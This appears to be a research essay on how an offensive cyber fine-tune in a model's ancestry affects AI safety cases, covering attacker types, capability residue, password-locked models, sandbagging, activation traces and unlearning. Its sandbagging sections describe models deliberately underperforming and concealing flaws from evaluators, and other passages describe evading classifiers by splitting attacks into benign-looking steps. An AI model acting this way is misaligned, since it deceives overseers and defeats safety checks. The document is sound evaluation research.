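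Anthropic's cyber safety case relies on classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June, Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The company invited its own staff, the UK AI Security Institute and participants in a bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding weaknesses, to attack Fable 5's classifiers. It concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal cyber tests, so the company can no longer argue simply that these models' weights lack the capability for cyberattacks.

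The safeguard argument still contains a smaller inability argument. Since Opus 4.8 answers the cyber requests that Fable 5's classifiers catch, the public is safe only if Opus 4.8 is too weak to be dangerous or is well enough protected. A full lineage record for Fable 5 would therefore have to cover Opus 4.8. It would also have to name the "other models" that, according to the system card, generated part of the training data.

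### Three attackers

Whether a safety case holds depends on what the attacker can do to the model. Three kinds of attacker cover most possibilities.

A prompt-only user sends requests to the finished product and faces every safeguard the developer has installed. They can rephrase their requests endlessly and connect the model to other software, but they can't change the weights.

A fine-tuning user pays for a service that trains a private copy of the model on examples the user supplies. The developer keeps the weights, can screen the examples, and can run classifiers on the resulting copy. Even so, the training may weaken the model's refusals or revive a dormant skill.

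Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without classifiers or account bans and train it without limit. Google's framework justifies guarding the weights of dangerous models on the grounds that whoever obtains or alters them may be able to remove the safeguards. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can do what the thief can.

### The inability argument, premise by premise

The inability argument that Clymer and colleagues set out in 2024 requires that the model be unable to cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, and that it fail tests of dangerous abilities even after evaluators have fine-tuned it to pass them. An argument that met this standard would cover all three attackers. The argument needs four premises: the developer has identified the dangerous uses, the tests are proxies for those uses, the evaluators drew out the model's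 full ability, and the results fall below the threshold.

Goemans and colleagues identify dangerous uses by combining an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person without technical expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Nobody can test every combination, so they propose testing the easiest ones, on the grounds that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This premise is reasonable for a model whose skills developed together in general training. But an agency might train a model intensively on one type of industrial controller and never on beginners' exercises. The premise is weaker if the public model descends from that model, because it might fail the easy tests and still be dangerous, but it is unaffected if the public model is only a sibling.

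Secrecy makes the list of dangerous uses harder to complete. Goemans and colleagues note that governments keep some attack methods secret and suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. Under a checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers should also consider sophisticated actors with undisclosed AI tools. A developer whose consumer model has a classified offensive relative knows that such a tool exists, because it supplied the model for it. If the people writing the public safety case can learn which attacks the offensive team found productive, they can add those attacks to the list, and the relative then strengthens the premise that the list is complete.

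The tests are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. They can stand in for real attacks only if models that do badly at the exercises also do badly at attacking real systems. Evaluators learn how closely exercise results match real ability from ordinary models and from people, and an offensive fine-tune might not fit the pattern. For instance, its training might emphasise staying undetected for weeks, which a short exercise doesn't measure. A descendant that kept this skill would be more dangerous than its score indicated.

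An offensive programme might also have run the same model on both the exercises and realistic practice networks. The developer could use its records to see how well results on the exercises predict results on the networks, and to choose better tests for the public model. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks on which the model does poorly. The programme's records would help the developer check for this bias, because the programme's operators wanted the model to succeed.

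A relative can affect the premise about elicitation more than any other, in either direction. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to try many prompts, give the model tools, and fine-tune it on examples of success until further effort brings little improvement. They acknowledge that a state may have better examples, such as a private database of software flaws, and could therefore get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Clymer and colleagues add that the assumptions behind fine-tuning as a test are "currently not well understood". A model may fail to learn from the examples even though it could do the task in another way.

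If the offensive model and the public model were trained from the same base, the offensive training was an elicitation experiment on that base, with better data than most evaluators will ever have. If the offensive model still fell well below the danger threshold, a thief with less data and computing power is unlikely to get the public model past it. This would strongly support the inability argument, provided that the offensive team trained for the same kind of attack and did not stop early, and that the public model's own training did not add much relevant skill, for example in programming.

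If the offensive model passed the threshold, the inability argument is weak against someone who steals the consumer model's weights and can obtain similar training data. The argument may still hold against a user who can only prompt the model, because that user can't repeat the training. Its strength against a user with fine-tuning access is somewhere in between, depending on how many examples the service accepts and how carefully the developer screens them.

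A consumer model descended from the offensive model is more worrying, because it has already had the offensive training. Later training may have left the skill in place but made it appear only with particular instructions, tools or formats, which the offensive team would know and the public evaluators might not.

The last premise is about the results. Ancestry doesn't change a score, but it can change how large a margin of safety the developer needs. Clymer and colleagues recommend such a margin, which developers can measure by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even the easy versions has a wide margin. But a descendant of an offensive model may fail them and still have a narrow margin if a little retraining would restore the skill.

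The results must also remain valid while the product is on sale. Barrett and colleagues point out that when a Google model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled test will stay below the critical level. That is reasonable if capability grows gradually. But if the developer built an update on the offensive branch before that test, the earlier results would apply to a different line of models.

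### What a clean test result is worth

An invented example shows how ancestry can change what a test result means. Suppose a public model with no offensive ancestry has a 5% chance of containing a hidden dangerous skill, and one with offensive ancestry has a 30% chance. The same tests detect the skill in 80% of the models that have it and never give a false positive. The table applies these figures to 1,000 models of each kind.

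| | No offensive ancestry | Offensive ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the hidden skill | 50 | 300 |
| Caught by the tests | 40 | 240 |
| Missed by the tests | 10 | 60 |
| All models with a clean result | 960 | 760 |
| Share of those with the hidden skill | About 1% | About 8% |

Every model in the last two rows passed the same tests, but those with offensive ancestry are about eight times as likely to be dangerous as those without it. A regulator that accepts a 1% risk should approve a model without offensive ancestry and reject one with it.

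The calculation is simpler in odds. When there are no false alarms, the odds of hidden skill after a clean result are the prior odds multiplied by the rate at which the tests miss the skill. The prior odds are 1 to 19 without offensive ancestry and 3 to 7 with it, which is about eight times higher. To bring both models to the same final risk, the developer must cut the miss rate for the model with offensive ancestry from 20% to about 2.5%, so the tests must detect about 97.5% of hidden skill instead of 80%.

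Repeating the tests would help only if each round failed for different reasons. Two independent rounds would miss hidden skill 4% of the time and bring the 8% down to 1.7%, and a third would bring it to about 0.3%. But a team that uses the same exercises and similar prompts in every round will probably miss the same things each time. A second team with access to the offensive programme's prompts and tasks would help much more.

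The example also assumes that the tests work equally well on both models. If the offensive training left a skill that appears only under unusual conditions, the tests might catch it just half the time, and the risk after a clean result would be about 18%.

The 30% figure is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If offensive ancestry raised the starting chance only from 5% to 6%, the risk after a clean result would be about 1.3%, and few regulators would care about the difference. Instead of guessing, a developer could measure the effect by comparing descendants of offensive models with matched controls, which are models trained the same way but without the offensive stage.

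### The safeguard argument, premise by premise

A developer that makes a safeguard argument has already conceded that the model is dangerous without protection, so the discovery of an offensive ancestor weakens the case less. The case depends on whether the protections hold against a specified attacker for as long as the model is on sale.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) considers a novice attacker who has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who can only send prompts. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member fulfils and how long it takes. If a member does something that would get a real account banned, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one. The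 developer then estimates how many novices would give up if faced with this much work, and compares the expected harm with what it would be if the model weren't available.

Lineage weakens the choice of attacker more than any other premise. The example includes a claim that the model adds no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices in one specified way. This is plausible for a model with roughly the knowledge of a good textbook, but much less so for one that inherited the skills of a state hacking team, because it might also help experienced criminals. They would have more money and patience than the attackers the red team was meant to imitate, so the developer would need to test the safeguards against them too.

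The set of harmful requests can also become outdated. An offensive team may have learned to divide an attack into steps that look like ordinary system administration, and a classifier trained on obvious attacks could let each step through. The team can strengthen the safeguards by sharing examples of these attacks with the people who build the classifier, but if it keeps them secret, the public model may be able to follow instructions that its safeguards don't detect.

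If the developer trained the classifiers separately, the model's ancestry doesn't affect how they work. It can affect refusals, which depend on the model's weights. Adversarial prompts often carry over between related models, so people who use a permissive relative every day may discover wording that also defeats the public model's refusals. They would learn much less about evading the classifiers if their own version ran without any.

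All of this assumes that nobody steals the weights. Clymer and colleagues (2024) make secure weights a prerequisite for any control argument, and weights are harder to secure when the model is shared. If a government network holds a copy of the public model's weights, a thief can take either copy, so the public safety case is limited by the security of the less protected one. A classified network may be very secure, but the developer might not be allowed to inspect it. If the network instead holds a separate offensive fine-tune, a thief who broke into it would get a different and probably more dangerous model. That would be a serious harm, but it belongs in the safety case for the offensive model.

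The assumptions behind the two cases may also conflict. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes checking that a developer's separate safety cases don't rest on incompatible assumptions. A developer might argue that the permissive government version is safe because only trusted people can use it, and that the public version is safe because outsiders know little about how to exploit the model. If staff move from the agency to private companies, they take that knowledge with them, which weakens the second assumption even if everyone followed the access rules for the government version.

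Finally, the safeguards have to remain effective over time. Clymer and colleagues propose in their 2025 example that the red team keep working after release, and that the developer be able to bring a growing risk back under control within about a month. In practice, monitoring can be incomplete. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, the company's offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters. An offensive relative doesn't make monitoring worse, but its users may find a weakness that they can't or won't report. The month allowed for repairs then wouldn't begin until someone else found it.

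### The objection that only the finished model matters

Two files with identical weights behave identically, however their developers made them. An engineer could reasonably conclude that lineage is a distraction, because good tests will reveal whether a model can hack, and if the best possible tests reveal nothing, its lineage makes no difference. The worked example supports this view, since as the catch rate approaches 100%, the risk after a clean result approaches zero for both models, whether the starting chance was 5% or 30%.

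The objection succeeds when the evaluators can do everything the attacker can. This is most plausible when users can only prompt the model and the task is narrow and well understood. The evaluators need to know which skill to look for, have examples at least as good as the attacker's, and both prompt and fine-tune the model. The developer must then release exactly the weights they tested. If all these conditions hold and the evaluators still find nothing, learning that the model had an offensive parent should hardly change the safety assessment.

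The safety case also succeeds when the tests find the skill. Anthropic has shown that the model behind Fable 5 is very good at cyberattacks, so if an offensive ancestor came to light, it would add little to the part of the case about capability. The developer would still want to know whether the red team and the classifiers had covered the skills the ancestor was trained for.

The objection is weakest when a developer relies on a clean test result to rule out misuse by a determined attacker. Evaluators have limited time, while a thief can keep training the model for years, and a state may have secret data that no evaluator has seen. Tests will miss some hidden skill under these conditions, so the starting probability still matters.

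Feakins and colleagues offer a broader reply from safety engineering. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on tests of the finished model and want developers to include evidence about how they trained it. A lineage record would be evidence of this kind.

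The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers understand how a crack in a wing leads to a crash, and they can calculate the effect of a design change, but nobody can yet use a model's training history to calculate what it will be able to do. Lineage is therefore weaker evidence than an aircraft's design records, and a developer shouldn't skip testing because a model has no offensive relatives. Lineage is more useful for deciding how much testing a model needs. In the invented example, evaluators who didn't know about the offensive parent would stop at a catch rate of 80% and believe they had reduced the risk to 1%, when it was actually 8%.

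## What remains of offensive training after further training

The invented example assumed that offensive ancestry raises the chance of a hidden skill from 5% to 30%. The real figure depends on how much attack training survives when a developer further trains the same weights to make a consumer product. No frontier developer appears to have published a measurement of this. In experiments on smaller models, skills often stopped appearing in a model's answers well before they left its weights, although some further training seems to have actually removed them.

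### Absent, suppressed and unrequested skills

A model may fail a hacking test because the skill is absent, meaning nothing left in its weights from earlier training would help it do the task or relearn it faster. The skill may instead be suppressed, meaning it is still in the weights but later training has taught the model to refuse or answer badly. Or the evaluators may have failed to bring the skill out because they chose the wrong prompt, gave the model no tools or stopped too early.

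Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and "possesses" one if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the skill itself, so it can ask the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French dictionary. Capability residue is broader because it also includes skill that no prompt brings out but that makes retraining quicker.

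An ordinary benchmark gives one score under one set of conditions, and a model could score zero for any of these reasons. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that the result can depend on who is asking. When an ordinary user asks GPT-5.5 to write a working exploit for a published flaw, either a classifier flags the chat or the model declines and offers a harmless substitute, but a security worker whom OpenAI has vetted gets the exploit. Anthropic gave Fable 5 the same weights as Mythos 5, so a cyber benchmark run on Fable 5 with its classifiers on mostly measures the classifiers.

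The score also depends on how evaluators organise the work. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents searched 15 open-source projects for flaws. Agents working separately found 21, while agents that coordinated and shared information found 266, using about four times as much text.

### How to measure residue

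Retraining can bring out a suppressed skill, but it can also teach a skill the model never had. Evaluators can tell these apart by retraining a matched control alongside the model they are investigating. Let S(n) be the score of the derived model, the one with offensive ancestry, after n steps of retraining on attack examples. Let C(n) be the control's score after the same n steps on the same examples. Then

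residue after n steps = S(n) − C(n).

If the derived model still shows its offensive skill openly, the residue is positive before any retraining (n = 0). If later training has suppressed the skill, the derived model and the comparison model may perform equally at first, but the derived model does better after a few steps of retraining. If the skill is absent, both models learn at the same rate and the residue stays near zero. Evaluators should also test both models with the same variety of prompts and tools before any retraining, since the right request alone may bring out the skill.

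With enough retraining, the control usually catches up with the derived model, so the residue shrinks again when n is large. A single measurement after thousands of steps could therefore miss it, so evaluators should report the whole curve of residue against n. They can also report how many fewer steps the derived model needs than the control to reach a given score.

The relevant part of the curve depends on the attacker's access. A user who can only send prompts is limited to n = 0. A customer with fine-tuning access may manage a small n, while someone who steals the model can keep training until its offensive ancestry hardly matters. Ancestry still matters for a skill that depends on data only the agency had, because the thief couldn't teach that skill to an ordinary model at any n but might revive it in a derived model with cruder examples. The retraining data should therefore resemble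 what an attacker could realistically obtain.

### What fine-tuning does to older skills

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) came close to making this measurement in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small language models to write simple stories with features such as foreshadowing or a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They used three methods, each at two learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), to produce six models. They then retrained all six to write twists again, along with a control whose original training had contained no twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist, and the last column subtracts the control's share from each model's.

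| Steps of retraining | Control | The six models | Residue in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% to 69% | 0 to 57 |
| 30 | 31% | 44% to 88% | 13 to 57 |
| 300 | 44% | 50% to 81% | 6 to 37 |
| 3,000 | 81% | 75% to 94% | −6 to 13 |

Four of the six models reached at least 81% within 30 steps. The control was at 44% after 300 steps and reached 81% by step 3,000, so it needed at least ten times as much retraining as those four.

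Two of the six models began at 12%, the same as the control, so a test without retraining would have found no difference. After 30 steps they had reached 44% and 56%, while the control had reached 31%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about sixteen stories. The gap between 44% and 31% would then be only two stories, so the pattern across all six models is much better evidence than any single comparison.

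In a simpler experiment, Jain and colleagues studied how a skill can seem to disappear. They trained a model to count particular letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b in strings that always had one more b than a. The model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. They call such a small adjustment on top of an old skill a "wrapper". When they fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons, the network's computing units, began to restore the original skill.

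The findings of Jain and colleagues may not apply directly to an offensive fine-tune, for two reasons. First, they found that a higher learning rate could change the underlying computation, and a developer's public training may be far longer and more varied than theirs. Second, their models learned the old skill in their original training, whereas an offensive fine-tune would add its skill later. If fine-tuning usually adds only a thin wrapper, the offensive training may itself be a thin wrapper over the base model's programming ability, and another round of fine-tuning could overwrite it.

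Further training can also damage a model's skills. In a 2026 experiment on finding flaws in code, a short round of unrelated chat training cut an ordinary model's success on the harder flaws from 71% to 32%. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, interpret this as a weakening of the model. Without a relearning test, it is hard to tell how much of the skill was lost and how much was still there but no longer showed.

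### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills in models to find out how easily evaluators could recover them. They fine-tuned the models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the good performance by further fine-tuning without the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

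When the answer was a long text, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password, and training on one difficulty level of mathematics unlocked the rest. Evaluators with only beginners' hacking exercises might therefore be able to bring out a suppressed advanced skill. But examples from a subject that wasn't locked weren't very effective, so ordinary programming exercises might not work.

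The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but usually fell well short of their full ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3's cyber skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Public evaluators who lack an agency's secret examples could have the same problem.

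The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training rewards the successes. This recovered most of the skill at programming and at explaining mistakes, but it worked poorly on mathematics, where the locked model so rarely got an answer right that there was little to reward. Reinforcement learning could also suit hacking, because a program can check whether an attack worked, but it may work poorly there too if the model never completes an attack.

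In a test with tiny models, those that had learned the lock hiding the skill during their original training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that had learned it through fine-tuning, though the number was still small.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can recover a suppressed skill, but weaker evidence that a skill survives unrelated training. The locking process trained the model to keep using the skill when given the password, and a consumer model's later training would not include that practice. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a password is a simple rule, and that a naturally hidden skill may be harder to bring out. They also didn't model a developer who tries to defeat the evaluators' fine-tuning.

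### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, and current models can do it at least when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers tested models on general-knowledge questions and then asked them to aim for a particular lower score. Models that were better at following instructions and reasoning were also more prone to sandbagging. A more capable public model could therefore imitate ignorance more convincingly, though failing when instructed to is different from deciding to fail.

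Finke and colleagues built a model that reported none of the harder flaws in a set of code samples, although it usually named them in its hidden reasoning. This behavior persisted through modest amounts of retraining. Evaluators who scored only the answers of a model like this would find no residue at small n, so they should also read its reasoning where they can.

Evaluators would like a detector that works without retraining. One candidate is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise deception from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. According to the review of the field in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a behavioural test. Evaluators give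 the model the same harmless questions with and without a note saying that the questions measure dangerous capabilities, and a lower score with the note suggests that the model is holding back. Evaluators testing an offensive descendant should also test a matched control, because caution learned in public training could affect both models.

Evaluators who have a model's weights may not need special techniques to uncover hidden capabilities. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) proposes ways to restore hidden performance by editing a model's internal state, but acknowledges that anyone able to use them could already bring out the hidden capability by fine-tuning.

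### Traces in a model's activations

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that researchers can read without knowing the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, trained for example on documents containing false facts or on bad medical advice. They fed 10,000 unrelated texts to each model and to its original version, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens (words or parts of words).

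The researchers could translate this average difference into the words it most resembles. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these words included "culinary". When they added an exaggerated form of the difference back to the model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training material whatever the prompt. They gave these results to an AI agent, which could also put five prompts to both models. The agent identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent limited to ordinary conversation, even with 50 prompts.

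This method may miss a secret offensive stage, because the traces faded quickly when the training data was more varied. Adding one unrelated document for every ten narrow ones reduced them substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the training. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The narrow training also came last in the 33 models, whereas in a consumer descendant a large amount of public training would follow it. Finding no trace would therefore be weak evidence against an offensive ancestor, although a clear trace would be strong evidence of narrow training.

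A model can also show traces of a subject without having any skill in it. A model trained on thousands of news articles about hacking might show many hacking-related words and still be unable to break into anything.

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare two models in more detail. They record both models' activations on about 200 million tokens of general text and train a separate network to describe them with a shared set of around 100,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. They then calculate how strongly each model uses each feature, which indicates whether training amplified or suppressed it. Another language model labels the features by subject. The method needs both sets of weights but not the fine-tuning data, so a developer could use it even if an agency wouldn't release the data.

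One test of the method used three models that had gone through unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge, in this case about weapons. The method predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy which other school and university subjects the models had become worse at, compared with 47% for random guessing. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 95%.) The method did less well on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. These tests measured side effects, and nobody has shown that the method can estimate hacking ability. It could still help evaluators decide what to test. For example, if a consumer model uses features related to industrial controllers far more strongly than its matched control does, evaluators should test whether it can attack them.

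### Memorised secrets

A model trained on an agency's files may retain facts as well as skills, such as the name of an informant or the layout of a foreign network. As AI improves, other models may become equally good at writing exploits, but they can't work out an informant's name by reasoning.

The retraining curve can't test whether a model retains classified facts, because retraining on a fact teaches the model that fact. Evaluators can instead give the derived model and the matched control the beginning of a classified sentence and compare the probabilities, p and q respectively, that they assign to the true ending. The score log₂(p/q) is zero if the classified training left no trace of that fact, and 10 if it made the true ending about a thousand times more likely. The control is necessary because a good model can predict some secrets from public information. To avoid handling real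 secrets, the developer could plant invented facts in the classified training data and test for those.

The work of Minder and colleagues suggests how much an outsider could recover. To earn a high grade for a model trained on false facts, their agent had to name specific details, such as an oven temperature. Across all 33 models, it earned one of the top two grades in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the agent limited to conversation. So an investigator can recover details without knowing what to look for, provided they have the weights from before and after the training. But the mixing experiments used 40,000 documents to implant each small set of facts, while an agency's archive might mention an informant only once.

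Suppressing an answer doesn't necessarily protect the fact behind it. Greenblatt and colleagues locked answers to multiple-choice questions that were largely factual, and examples from one subject often restored correct answers in others. But the models had learned much of that knowledge from large amounts of public text, so it was probably more durable than a fact from a single report. These experiments didn't test whether someone could extract a classified document from a consumer model after months of public training.

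Memorised secrets also complicate tests of skill. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tested Anthropic's model on zero-days, which are flaws nobody was previously known to have discovered. They reasoned that a model can't have memorised a flaw that wasn't in its training data, so finding one demonstrates real skill. This is sound for a model with an ordinary history, but an intelligence agency may have known about such a flaw for years, and a descendant of its model might remember it.

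### The argument that hacking skill comes from general training

An offensive fine-tune may add so little to a modern model that hardly any of its effect could remain after further training. Carlini and colleagues write of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute these capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and argue that the same improvements make a model better at both repairing and attacking software.

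Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.6, an earlier general model. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. In another test, the researchers ran the models from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take complete control of any.

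Outside testers have seen a similar pattern. Johnson reports that XBOW, a security company, tested OpenAI's general models and found that GPT-5 missed 40% of vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without access to a program's source code than GPT-5 had done with it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginners' tasks, whereas Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits.

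OpenAI's specialised cyber models allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI released the first GPT-5.5-Cyber as a preview in May 2026. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports that it scored 81.9% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws. The preview's parent, GPT-5.5, scored 81.8%. OpenAI had said it trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend a significant increase in capability.

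The full version followed in June. OpenAI described it as "more permissive and more capable", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The Decoder published OpenAI's scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Full GPT-5.5-Cyber | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 |
| ExploitGym: turning flaws into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.55 |
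| SEC-bench Pro: long searches for flaws | 63.1% | 69.8% | 6.7 |

Some of this difference could come from fewer refusals rather than new skill. The preview was also more permissive than GPT-5.5, but it gained only 0.1 points on CyberGym. If OpenAI tested all three models in the same way, the full version's gain of 3.8 points probably reflects greater skill and not just fewer refusals. The gain on ExploitGym is much larger, but there is no preview score to compare it with, so fewer refusals might explain more of it.

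GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialist model, soon lost its lead. In a later OpenAI evaluation of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, the company's next general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, outperformed it. The new specialist, GPT-5.6-Cyber, also did worse than Sol on that test, and OpenAI thinks this was partly because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. If one generation of general progress improves a model more than specialised training does, whatever remains of that training in a consumer model may soon make little practical difference.

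I find this argument persuasive for broad hacking skill, but less so for some other kinds of offensive training. On ExploitGym, the specialist completed about 50% more tasks than its parent, and writing exploits is the skill in these tests closest to a real attack. OpenAI also built its cyber models for defenders, whereas an agency could teach its model secret software flaws and ways to avoid detection, which other models would be slow to pick up through general progress.

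The argument also doesn't make the consumer model safe. If general training supplies most of the skill, a sibling with no offensive ancestry is almost as dangerous as a descendant, and the developer can't use the inability argument for either.

### An experiment to measure the difference

To find out how much of the offensive training remains after public training, a developer could make three consumer models from one base. The first, the matched control, goes straight to public training. The second gets offensive training first. The third first gets the same amount of training on ordinary programming instead. All three get the same public data in the same order.

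The developer then retrains each model on the same attack examples and tests it after 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, on an isolated network with the classifiers off. Some kinds of attack should appear only in the tests, to check whether retraining on one skill restores another. If the model with offensive ancestry learns faster than both of the others, the offensive material has left an effect beyond general coding ability. If the model with extra programming practice learns just as fast, general coding ability is the better explanation.

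The developer should also test the offensive model before its public training, to learn how much skill there was to lose. Suppose it scores 40% and the base model scores 26%, so the offensive training added 14 points. If the consumer descendant scores 7 points above the matched control, about half of that gain has survived.

The experiment would need many tasks to detect a small residue. If two models each attempt a separate set of N independent tasks and succeed about 30% of the time, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is roughly √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / N). A gap of 5 points equals two standard errors when N is about 670. Giving both models the same tasks would usually reduce that number. The developer should also repeat the training several times, because the results can vary from run to run.

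University researchers could now use small open models and public hacking exercises to test whether offensive skill fades during training for public release, and how quickly it returns with retraining. They could do this in a secure laboratory and delete the retrained models afterwards. Only someone with access to a classified programme could measure what that programme's data adds.

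## Removing offensive capability, or keeping it from being inherited

A developer that finds leftover hacking skill in a consumer model can try to train the skill out (unlearning) or rebuild the product from weights and data that never contained it. In published tests, unlearning sharply lowers scores, but most of the lost ability usually returns within a few hundred steps of retraining. Rebuilding is more reliable, and it may take fairly little compute if the offensive training came late and the developer still has the checkpoint from before it.

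### How unlearning works

The developer starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the skill to remove, such as working exploits. The retain set contains examples of what the model should still do well, such as ordinary programming. Training then minimises a single number, the loss, which combines the two aims. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, write it as

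loss = λ × (forget loss) + (1 − λ) × (retain loss).

The retain loss is the usual training error, which falls as the model assigns the retain text a higher probability. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the forget loss is the log-probability of the forget text, so it falls as that text becomes less likely. The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, to set the weight of forgetting relative to retaining.

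This simple forget loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it long after the model has stopped producing the text. The changes eventually damage the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces this problem by comparing the model with its original version. Once the forget text has become much less likely than it was originally, the pressure to make it even less likely fades.

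The strictest standard for unlearning is a model equivalent to one that never saw the data to be forgotten. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) call this true forgetting in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to mid-2026. They distinguish it from suppressing answers and from weakening the model's internal representation of the knowledge. They consider true forgetting the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, including attack techniques, and conclude that no family of methods they reviewed achieves it.

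Usually nobody has a model that was never exposed to the unwanted knowledge to compare against, because that knowledge came from documents scattered through the original training data. An offensive fine-tune is easier because its attack training was a distinct stage, so the developer can train a matched control from the earlier checkpoint and compare the two.

### Gradients, activations and localised edits

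Gradient-based methods, such as gradient ascent and NPO, change the probabilities of the model's outputs. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) adds a calculation of the side effects. Let g be the direction in weight space that suppresses the forget text fastest, and let H be a table of how strongly changes in the weights affect ordinary outputs. The method changes the weights by ηH⁻¹g, where η is the step size. Suppose g pushes two weights equally, and the weights don't interact, but the entry in H for one is 100 times larger because it matters more to ordinary outputs. That weight moves only a hundredth as far as the other.

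The test of this method used a model with 7 billion weights and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Accuracy fell from 64% to 30% in biology and from 45% to 28% in cybersecurity. Guessing would score 25%. The method disturbed the model's answers to ordinary instructions about 40% less than the next-best method did.

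Representation-based methods change the model's activations instead. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to push its activations on forget text towards a random direction, so the later layers receive something close to noise. It also keeps the activations on retain text close to their original values.

Localised editing tries to find the parts of the network that carry the skill and change only those. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) pair each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. They copy one component's activations from the harmless run into the hazardous run and measure how much the model's preference for the right answer weakens, then do the reverse. In one model, Qwen3-8B, the most important fifth of components accounted for about 58% of the total effect.

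Das and Roy then look for the directions in which the paired activations differ, set aside the parts that ordinary tasks also use, and suppress the rest. A final round of unlearning changes about 1% of the weights in the selected components. Average accuracy across the three WMDP subjects fell from 62% to 39%, and the model kept 96% of its general performance. Gradient ascent across the whole model reduced accuracy by about as much but preserved only 87% of general performance.

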